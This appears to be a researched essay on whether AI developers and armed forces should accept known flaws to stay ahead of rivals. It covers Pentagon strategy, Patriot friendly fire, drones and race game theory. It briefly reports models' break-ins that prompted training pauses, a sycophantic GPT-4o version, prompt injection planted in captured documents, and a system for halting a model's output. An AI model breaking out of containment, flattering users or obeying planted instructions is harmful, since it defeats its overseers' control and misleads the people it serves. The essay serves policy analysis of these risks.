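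The timing gives some reason to suspect that competition influenced OpenAI's decision, but doesn't establish that it did. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely for business customers, and the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But a company that had planned to launch a product in October and then needed several weeks of repairs would probably have released it in November anyway.

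OpenAI has since accepted some lasting constraints. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the release, it wrote that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It has also built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop it. These measures contain a badly behaved model better than the July sandbox did, but they don't correct its behaviour, and employees and customers still use models with internet access.

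## What flaws have armed forces accepted in AI systems?

AI companies rarely say in writing that competition is a reason to accept a flaw. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, came close to saying so in his 9 January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War, the government's new name for the Department of Defense. He told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

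Hegseth did not define "imperfect alignment". In AI research, the term means that a system does not reliably do what its developers and users intend, but officials also use "alignment" for agreement between offices. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes a nearly identical line from a speech he gave that month, next to a complaint about slow committees, so he may have meant either. Under both meanings, the phrase concerns a general policy and does not show that anyone had told him about a specific defect in a system.

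The memorandum is much clearer about competition. In it, Hegseth calls military AI a race and an arms race and claims that the United States is already ahead, though he names no rival country in the public text. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the leading country may have reason to hurry if a hostile rival is close behind, but Hegseth doesn't estimate the size of the US lead.

### What the memorandum orders

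Hegseth wants the military to use the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A month leaves little time to find flaws that a developer missed, but enough to read about the ones it found. OpenAI, for example, published GPT-6.2 Astra's known flaws on the day it released the model. A military office that adopted such a model on schedule would be deploying it with a known flaw, unless the office limited what the model could do.

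Prompt injection is a greater concern in war than in an office. Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven leading projects, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Such agents may need to read captured documents or intercepted messages, and an enemy could plant instructions in either.

The seven projects must report every month on how quickly they deploy. The department's AI office also ranks a wider group of projects by speed and impact. Hegseth asks for measures of how much people use the systems and how much the systems help a mission, but the public text requires no count of errors or accidents. A project leader who delays a release to repair a flaw will therefore immediately look worse on the speed measure, while the benefit of the repair may not appear in any measure.

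The strategy lists testing and certification, alongside contracting and hiring, as "blockers" that the department must eliminate. This could mean that testing is itself an obstacle, or that officials should remove whatever slows it down. They could do the latter without reducing safety by adding test ranges and speeding up paperwork. The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

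Hegseth has defended a similar trade-off in weapons buying generally. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Acquisition risk is mainly the risk of wasting money on something that fails, and operational risk is the danger to troops who lack what they need. The trade-off makes sense if the department buys several designs, tests them and abandons the bad ones. If it skips the tests, troops discover the faults themselves, which turns acquisition risk into operational risk. The CFR article supports faster buying but warns that reforms will fail if they undermine testing.

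A later memorandum on defences against drones builds the same preference into procedure. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the department's announcement, officials must treat delay as an operational risk. If they refuse a request to use a counter-drone system, they must give written reasons to a joint task force, and if they take longer than 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. They may approve a system temporarily if tests show a low or manageable risk, and they need not repeat a safety review unless something important has changed. The policy makes refusing a request more trouble for an official than approving it, though it doesn't authorise anyone to compromise public safety.

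### Which tests still apply

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They cover weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has chosen. Both kinds must undergo realistic testing against an enemy that adapts, however the department buys them. Later software changes also need testing to check that they have not weakened critical safety features.

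Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need, but not the directive's separate section on testing. However, the Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements, and this power might cover the directive because it is department policy, not law. Hegseth did not specify in his memorandum whether it does.

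The directive does not require weapons to be free of known flaws. It calls for designers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it gives no number for an acceptable level. Before fielding a weapon, officials must also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct bad behaviour discovered in use, which would be unnecessary if testing were expected to find every flaw.

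Many military AI systems fall outside the directive. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system, so a chatbot that drafts plans is not covered. Software that recommends targets is harder to classify. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that such software should itself count as a weapon system because it may decide what to strike and when.

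The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 text as the latest version in March 2026. In June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, which made it due in early September. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending, and the rules may have changed since.

Federal law also requires major weapons programmes to complete operational testing, in which ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions, before full production. The board cannot waive this requirement. An independent office in the Pentagon oversees the tests and reports to Congress, but the law lets the department go ahead even after a bad result. The requirement often doesn't apply to smaller programmes, a category that includes many drone and software projects.

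In May 2025, Hegseth cut the independent testing office to 46 people, about half its previous size, and called the eliminated work redundant. A smaller office can oversee fewer programmes closely. The cut is hard to attribute to the AI race, because it affected tests of ships and aircraft as much as tests of AI, and Hegseth was reducing staff across the department.

A military command that wants autonomous weapons may also be allowed to test them. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, partly because the purchasing system does not keep up with technology, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate bill that would create a similar command that could run its own operational tests. The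 existing services already run such tests, but testers under this arrangement could have the same reason to avoid critical findings that the Drell panel saw in reviews of nuclear weapons.

Some recent rules are stricter. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that treats AI-written code as unverified. A human must review and approve any AI-written change to software that safety or security depends on.

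### A presidential demand for reliable AI

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, contains Trump's order to update the directive. It requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Under its definitions, a reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended use. A steerable system is one whose internal behaviour people can shape to pursue chosen objectives, and a controllable system is one they can monitor and correct.

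Current language models struggle to meet this standard. A model open to prompt injection is not very robust. Steerability is close to what AI researchers call alignment, which no known method fully achieves. The White House also orders research into all four qualities, which suggests that its officials considered them unsolved. The order sets no failure rate above which an agency must reject a system.

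The same document tells agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, says that speed and safeguards are both required, but that a standard is only as good as the means of checking it. The White House did order standard testing methods within 120 days, as well as plans for an AI test range. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with President Biden's policy than the document's language suggests, but he is less sure that the administration will carry out the parts about accountability.

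One clause could make flaws harder to repair. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from a supplier that switches off its model mid-operation. But it means that a company that discovers a dangerous fault cannot withdraw the model on its own authority, as OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. The restriction will do little harm if officials can approve an urgent repair in hours, but a great deal if approval takes months.

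### Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons

The clause was partly a response to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems, and turned to other companies.

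Only the limit on weapons concerns reliability. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced models at the time were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and he offered to help make the models more reliable. The limit on surveillance was about civil liberties and would apply even if a model worked perfectly.

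The Pentagon's demand does not prove that it planned to put an unreliable model in charge of a weapon. Directive 3000.09 would still have required tests, and the department objected on principle to a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. Nguyen writes that the dispute was over control of deployed systems and the limits on their use. The two sides could have agreed on how often the model makes mistakes and still had this dispute.

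The dispute still affects how the military may handle flaws in future. Hegseth's January strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" wording in all AI service contracts within 180 days, and the White House order directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. A supplier that believes its model is unfit for some task can warn the department but will find it harder to forbid that use. If officials deploy the model after such a warning, they are responsible for deploying it with a known flaw. By the start of October 2026, a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to C4ISRNET.

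### What auditors found inside the Pentagon

*Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) on 14 October 2026, gives an outside view of how the Pentagon manages such risks. GAO audits the government for Congress. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, including systems that recognise targets.

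KJZZ reports that six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, as those principles recommend.

These answers are weaker evidence than they may appear. Careful teams identify risks, and the published figures do not show how many of those risks remained when a system went into use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten projects out of 378 are too few to represent the whole department. The most worrying answers came from the three officials who did not know about monitoring, because a team that stops monitoring a system will not learn about the flaws that appear in use.

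The Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks the Pentagon had set itself in 2022 were still incomplete. A council meant to help parts of the department solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

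Hegseth's strategy cannot explain that gap, because he issued it five months after the council had resumed. Officials told GAO that other work, such as guidance on generative AI, had kept them from organising meetings, and that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation. Competition may have influenced which work came first, but ordinary neglect explains most of this. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

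### Patriot's friendly-fire deaths in 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile, is the best documented case of an automated weapon with a flaw that its owners had seen beforehand. Its software is older and rule-based, and does not learn from data as modern AI does. But it classifies what the radar detects, and the crew may have only seconds to decide whether to trust the classification.

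On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both men on board. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery's crew believed they were under attack. On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 after the system wrongly indicated an incoming ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

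The British inquiry into the first death found several causes. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, the crew had trained on a limited range of situations, and the battery lacked some of its communications equipment. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed too.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the identification system had already performed badly in many training exercises. Its task force was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for years, wrote that earlier tests had also revealed misclassified targets, and that neither the software upgrades nor the crews' training had properly addressed them. So the Army knew about the general weakness, but it is less clear what the commanders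 who sent the batteries to Kuwait had heard.

Nobody has shown that a race with another country kept the Army from repairing the identification system in the 1990s, when the United States had no close rival. Repairs would have involved several services, because the signal depends on equipment in both the aircraft and the battery, and each service could regard the problem as another's responsibility. Once the war began, there was also a good reason to keep the batteries in operation, because Iraq was firing ballistic missiles at Kuwait. Patriot engaged nine of them, apparently with success.

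A low error rate made the danger easy to overlook. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, so two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 flights. But the defence shot down those two friendly aircraft while facing only nine ballistic missiles. A defence that tracks thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile needs an extremely low rate of false alarms.

A battery of this kind would probably not need the senior review under the 2023 directive, which exempts operator-supervised defences that protect a site from fast or massed attacks. The exemption is based on the assumption that a person who can stop the weapon is a safeguard. The crews in 2003 were only a partial safeguard, because they could hold fire but relied on information from the software.

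### Drone boats and battlefield software

The evidence from recent American programmes is more often of test failures than of harm in combat. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a Navy trial off California in which one autonomous boat stalled and another ran into it and jumped over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters traced the incidents to software faults and human error.

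One of the manufacturers, BlackSea, was already building dozens of boats a month for the Navy, so production had run ahead of the software. One stated reason for the Pentagon's hurry to buy autonomous boats was its concern about a war with China over Taiwan. But trials exist to reveal such faults, and the Pentagon paused a contract with one software supplier after the collision. Building hulls early also risks fairly little if engineers can install better software later. The Navy would have accepted the flaw only if it had sent the boats on missions before correcting it.

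The Army found a different kind of flaw in a prototype of its new command network, which gathers battlefield data and helps commanders act on it. In September 2025, an Army technology official warned in an internal memorandum that the network was "very high risk". The Army could not control who saw what, or verify that the software was secure. After the memorandum became public, the Army said it had already dealt with the problems. Outsiders cannot check that claim. If it is true, the Army repaired a known flaw within weeks, probably because the warning reached people who could act on it and the fix did not require new hardware.

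### Ukrainian and Russian drones under fire

Ukraine has more experience than any other country of choosing unreliable autonomous weapons over a worse alternative. Electronic jamming often cuts a drone's link to its pilot just before the drone reaches its target. Ukrainian companies responded with software that keeps the drone on course for the last few hundred metres, after the pilot has chosen a target.

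In a 2025 study of Ukrainian practice, the researcher Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At a 15% hit rate, a unit needs almost seven drones for each hit, while at 75% it needs fewer than two. Soldiers can therefore have good reason to accept software that fails a quarter of the time. The estimate is best treated as a rough guide, because companies in the war want to sell their products and both sides guard their results.

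The estimate also covers only one type of failure. A drone that misses and falls in a field wastes a few hundred dollars, whereas one that locks onto an ambulance may kill the people inside. Hit rates do not distinguish between these failures. In the most common Ukrainian arrangement, a person still selects the target, which makes hitting the wrong one less likely, but the software can still lose the target and follow something else.

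The war made Ukrainian units more willing to use imperfect weapons, but they also found out faster which ones failed too often, and rejected them. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that many small American drones could not cope with Russian jamming, and that Ukrainian forces had turned to cheaper Chinese products.

Much less is known about Russian decisions. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. The agency's analysts had examined captured drones. This kind of examination can show what a system contains, but not how often it hits the wrong target or what Russian commanders know about its errors. Ukraine also has reason to present Russian weapons as dangerous, and Russian manufacturers have reason to exaggerate their abilities.

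### What Chinese military authors have written

China's armed forces publish no comparable test results, so outsiders depend largely on what Chinese officers and engineers write in professional journals. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles on military AI. Many of the writers worried about whether commanders could trust AI systems, the lack of good combat data and weak testing methods. Some feared that a malfunction could escalate a crisis.

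These articles show that Chinese specialists know about much the same weaknesses as American specialists do, but not how the Chinese armed forces respond to them. An engineer who writes that testing is inadequate may be describing a real obstacle or asking for more money. The articles Bresnick reviewed also appeared before the rapid progress of the last few years. And a government can allow open debate in journals while ordering a weapon into service before it is ready.

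The evidence nevertheless does little to support the White House order's claim that America's competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The order cites no source, although the government may have secret intelligence. If both governments believe this of each other, Tan's saviour premium applies to both.

### When troops are safer with a flawed system

Armed forces suffer more of the harm from an unreliable weapon than many companies do. A missile that misidentifies aircraft can kill the army's own pilots, and a drone that loses its way may leave its operators exposed. Troops who do not trust a system may leave it switched off. Owen Daniels, an analyst at the same Georgetown centre, tells Military Times that responsible AI should count as "the same as operationally effective AI". GAO notes that the Pentagon introduced its responsible AI programme partly to speed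 up adoption, on the theory that people adopt what they trust. If that theory is right, cutting tests to move faster could slow adoption.

In war, though, waiting carries a risk that the earlier rule for deploying with a flaw leaves out. An AI company that delays a product may lose its lead, but an army that switches off its air defence for repairs may lose soldiers that night, even if the enemy has no AI.

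Suppose a flawed air defence system saves ten lives and kills one friendly pilot in an average month, and engineers need a month to fix it. Switching it off for that month would result in nine more deaths. But if enemy attacks fell to a twentieth of their former number while friendly aircraft flew as often as before, the system would save half a life a month and still kill one pilot, so switching it off would be safer. A decision to accept a flaw during heavy bombardment therefore needs to be reviewed when attacks subside.

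Commanders can often restrict a system rather than use it fully or switch it off. If they let it fire automatically at ballistic missiles but required a second check before it fired at anything resembling an aircraft, it might save 9.8 lives a month instead of ten and kill a pilot only once every two months. The net gain would be 9.3 lives a month, more than if they left the system unrestricted or switched it off. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why the need for air defence in 2003 did not by itself justify the way the Patriot batteries operated.

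The calculation is harder for offensive weapons, because the people they save and the people they endanger are usually on different sides. An army knows at once when it loses its own pilots, but it may never learn that its software mistook a civilian for a soldier. The enemy's civilians also have no say in whether the army buys the weapon. This is the most serious form of the hazard externality. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians whatever the military advantage, partly because armies would otherwise give those deaths too little weight.

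## Is it ever right to accept the flaw in order to stay ahead?

In his January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth treats slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment but offers little argument for this. Fuller arguments come from writers who agree that advanced AI is dangerous but still want their own side to reach it first. Most of them discuss AGI or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and few defend leaving a particular flaw unfixed. Their reasons are still relevant to anyone deciding whether to stop and fix a flaw.

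### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for staying ahead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in his series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could decide a war. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. A dictator with such a lead could conquer other countries. He could also replace soldiers and police with obedient machines, which would remove the usual ways of overthrowing him. If losing means this, a rival's victory is almost as bad as a disaster, and enmity (e) is close to 1.

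Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead improves safety. He thinks developers may have to slow down at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can control their systems. A country two years ahead could use part of its lead to do this, while a country two months ahead would have no time to spare.

Delay also has drawbacks. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), presents this argument before opposing it. AI that works as intended could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and people who need those benefits lose out by waiting. Alignment research may also need more capable systems, both to study and to help with the research.

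Whether avoiding a delay justifies releasing a flawed system depends on how much harm the flaw could do. Suppose a medical AI would save 1,000 lives a month and a repair takes three months, so waiting means 3,000 more deaths. If the flaw carries a 1% risk of an accident that kills 100,000 people, releasing the system now would cause 1,000 deaths on average and is the better choice. At a 5% risk, the average rises to 5,000 deaths, and waiting is better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. Risking such an event to avoid the same three-month delay would be worthwhile only if its probability were below about 1 in 33,000.

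American officials mostly rely on the fear of losing. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and called victory imperative. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." In May 2026, President Trump postponed an order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of new AI models, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release. The postponement is stronger evidence than the slogans, because Trump gave rivalry as his reason for holding back a safety measure. But David Sacks, an influential former adviser, had also opposed the order, and Trump may have had other reasons.

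Academic defences are rarer. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argued in a 2025 collection from RAND, a research organisation, that faster development of AGI could make relations between states more stable. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a 2026 Harvard student debate in which one team called technological inferiority the most dangerous risk and preferred an imperfect strategy today to a perfect one tomorrow. The organisers assigned the teams, so the students did not necessarily believe what they argued.

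### Would a lead gained by skipping repairs pay for safety later?

The argument that a lead leaves time for safety work is a good reason to want a lead, but a weaker reason to skip a repair. There are ways to pursue a lead that don't require anyone to release a flawed system. Aschenbrenner, who does not propose accepting flaws and regards a close race as the most dangerous situation, wants AI companies to protect their models and research from theft and to build their computing centres in the United States. According to Ferguson, Anthropic called in May 2026 for the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months through tighter controls on chip exports and on distillation, which is training one company's model on the outputs of another's.

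Suppose a country puts off a three-month repair until it is further ahead, then stops for three months to fix the flaw. It ends up with the same lead as if it had fixed the flaw first, but people have lived with the danger in the meantime. The plan makes sense only if three months of safety work would achieve more later than now, or if early release brings something lasting, such as customers.

Safety work might well achieve more later if advanced AI can do much of it. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that racing shortens the time available. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them.

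The country or company must also keep its promise to stop. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team that planned to automate alignment research. It disbanded the team in 2024, reportedly without having provided the computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training in the summer of 2026, but they did so after the break-ins by their models. These pauses are better evidence that companies stop after an alarm than that they follow a plan to use up their lead.

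A comfortable lead also weakens the case for accepting a flaw. In an invented example, a three-month repair lowers the chance of winning from 90% to 88% for a country two years ahead, and from 60% to 30% for a country two months ahead. Even at e = 1, under the earlier rule for deploying with a flaw, the first country would tolerate a risk of only about 2%. The second would tolerate 50%, but it would then have no lead left to use for safety work.

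### The case against

In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig questions the pursuit of technological superiority. He accepts that the United States has strong reasons to seek better technology than its opponents. But he expects complex new technologies to cause accidents, and an arsenal that deters attacks doesn't prevent accidents. Rivals also tend to copy an invention soon after it appears, often with lower safety standards and less money for precautions. An escaped pathogen or a malfunctioning AI system in one country can then harm all the others. So if the United States fields a new kind of weapon with a flaw to stay ahead, foreign copies with the same flaw may later endanger the country.

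*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three dangers in a race between the United States and China. A country that starts a race may lose it. The race may lead to war, because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack first. And humanity may lose control of superintelligent AI, which would harm the winner as much as the loser.

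The risk of war is a stronger argument against seeking dominance than against leaving a flaw unfixed. Ferguson thinks China has good reason to feel insecure and might try to take control of the Taiwan Strait, since Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Even a perfectly safe American AI system could provoke China to do this.

Imperfect alignment is a flaw that could lead to loss of control. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who fear defeat might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In reply to Aschenbrenner, Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home, so even a safe victory might be worth less than Aschenbrenner assumes.

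Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's systems, but not one that is a single step behind. To get far enough ahead, the leader would have to prevent the theft of its models, which AI companies cannot yet do against a determined state. Rivals might also sabotage its data centres. If they are right, a few months gained by skipping a repair would give the leader little advantage. If the leader progressed fast enough to get that far ahead, it would also be more likely to lose control of its systems.

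Their other objection is that much safety research consists of tests that reveal whether a system is dangerous, and a developer gains little from learning about flaws if competition prevents it from stopping when a test goes badly.

A competitor that accepts a flaw to stay ahead will probably face the same choice with its next model. If it accepts a 5% risk of disaster in each of five successive releases, the total risk is about 23%, and the race may still not be over. Anyone arguing for accepting a small risk "just this once" should therefore account for the later releases where the same argument would apply.

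The argument for accepting a flaw works only if the rival is close enough for the repair to change who wins, the rival's victory would be very bad, and the flaw is unlikely to cause a disaster. Critics need to refute only one of these premises, but they have to do so for the particular flaw. Much of what they write about human extinction is irrelevant to a flaw such as an assistant sometimes booking the wrong flight. Their case is also weaker if the rival is certain to race, because most of the danger would then exist whatever the other developer did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, which they consider unrealistic.

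### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do. In the usual version, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present it, each side gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 points and its rival gets 0.

They then lower the value of racing together from 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may fail to dominate. Racing against a restrained rival now gains nothing over restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

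This is a smaller change than it sounds, because racing still never does worse than holding back under the new figures, and it does better (1 instead of 0) if the rival races. A cautious government unsure of its rival would still race. The case for restraint therefore depends on their further claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

In the online post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, the answer depends on the probability of disaster. Its model assumes that a safe victory is as good as a defeat is bad, that nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence, and that each side is equally likely to win if both build it. The table below gives the average value of each outcome to one side, with a safe victory worth 1, a defeat −1 and a disaster −9.

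| What happens | 5% risk of disaster | 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both sides build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| The rival builds alone | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At a 5% risk, each side does better by building whatever its rival does, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, each side does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. If one side holds back, the other is then not tempted to build, but both may still build out of fear that the other will.

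The change comes at a risk of 10%, or 1/(1 + 9), which is the value of victory divided by that value plus the loss from a disaster. If victory were as good as a disaster is bad, the change would come at 50%. A reader of the post points out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will abolish ageing might value victory that highly. People who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about whether restraint is possible.

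The same table applies to a flaw that both sides can fix, provided that if only one side skips the repair, that side is certain to win. If both fix it, each has an even chance of a safe victory, which is worth 0 on average, as in the first row. But skipping a repair rarely guarantees victory. If it raises the chance of winning only from 50% to 75%, a side whose rival makes the repair is no longer tempted to skip it once the risk reaches just under 7%.

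The model assumes that both sides give the same estimate of the risk. If one government puts it at 5% and the other at 20%, the first will build whatever the other does. The second would otherwise hold back, but if it realises that the first will build, it will build too, because its payoff is −1.80 if it builds and −2.60 if it doesn't.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), also starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. In his model, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike make the rivalry worse, while shared dangers such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. Root and the philosophy teacher agree that the shared danger is important, but neither has measured it. In both models, the values the author chooses determine the type of game.

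### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, judging by its public statements and actions. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, who wrote that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cited low government investment in the most advanced systems, the movement of researchers between countries, and the many leading models that anyone can download.

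China's published plans are ambitious, but they mostly concern the use of AI. In 2017 its government set a goal to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, but no target date for superintelligence.

Spending figures support the same conclusion. In February 2025 Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing and AI over three years. Ferguson assumes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will together invest $4 trillion to $9 trillion over five years. Even at the lower figure, each would invest on average more than ten times as much per year as Alibaba promised. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different dates, Alibaba is one company among several, and Chinese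 state money is harder to trace.

Some evidence suggests that China is racing towards superintelligence or could start to. Alibaba's chief executive named superintelligence as his company's goal in September 2025, and NBC News reported the following month that China was starting to talk about it. China could also expand quickly if it chose to. Aschenbrenner notes that in a decade China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and Ferguson adds that it builds data centres faster. A company that is behind may publish its models freely to win users, and a secret state programme would leave little public evidence.

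People who believe China is racing may still disagree about whether to race against it. In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected China to start racing once its leaders understood what was at stake, and he advised the United States to prepare for that. Ferguson believes the two countries are already in a barely controlled race, but he concludes that they need an arms control agreement.

When a company decides whether to repair a flaw before release, China's long-term aims usually matter less than what any rival can release during the repair. An American AI company's closest rival is usually another American company. If OpenAI skips a three-week repair to launch before Anthropic, the dangers of Chinese dominance do little to justify that decision.

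### How belief in a race can produce one

Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race existed, because it might make cooperation harder and encourage developers to cut corners. The stag hunt shows how this could happen. With the values in the table and a 20% risk of disaster, a government does better to hold back unless it thinks the chance that its rival will build is above about 56%. A speech or a news report that raises its estimate from 50% to 60% can change its decision, even though the rival has done nothing. The rival then sees a real American or Chinese programme and has good reason to start its own.

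The forum essay *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's account of a struggle between nations helps create the dangerous world he describes. He could answer that a government that ignores a real rival is also in danger, and the essay's argument does not show that he is wrong about China.

Some of those who spread the idea of a race gain from it. Rendall and colleagues, drawing partly on a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, report that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. A company that wants less regulation or more government support has an interest in making the rival look close. That is a reason to check the company's claims, but it doesn't make them false.

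The word "race" may mislead. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which reserves the term "arms race" for rivals whose military spending grows by more than 10% a year instead of the usual 4% or 5%. In the 2020 fiscal year, the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, or 0.7% of its budget. Raising the whole budget by 10% through AI alone would have required about $70 billion more. These figures are old and leave out private companies, which do most of the spending on AI. Scharre also objects, independently of the figures, that AI is a general technology like electricity and most of its uses are not weapons.

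He prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure. He still worries that armed forces that believe they are in a race may skip tests and field unsafe systems. CNAS (2019) went further, arguing that this is a greater danger for each country than falling behind.

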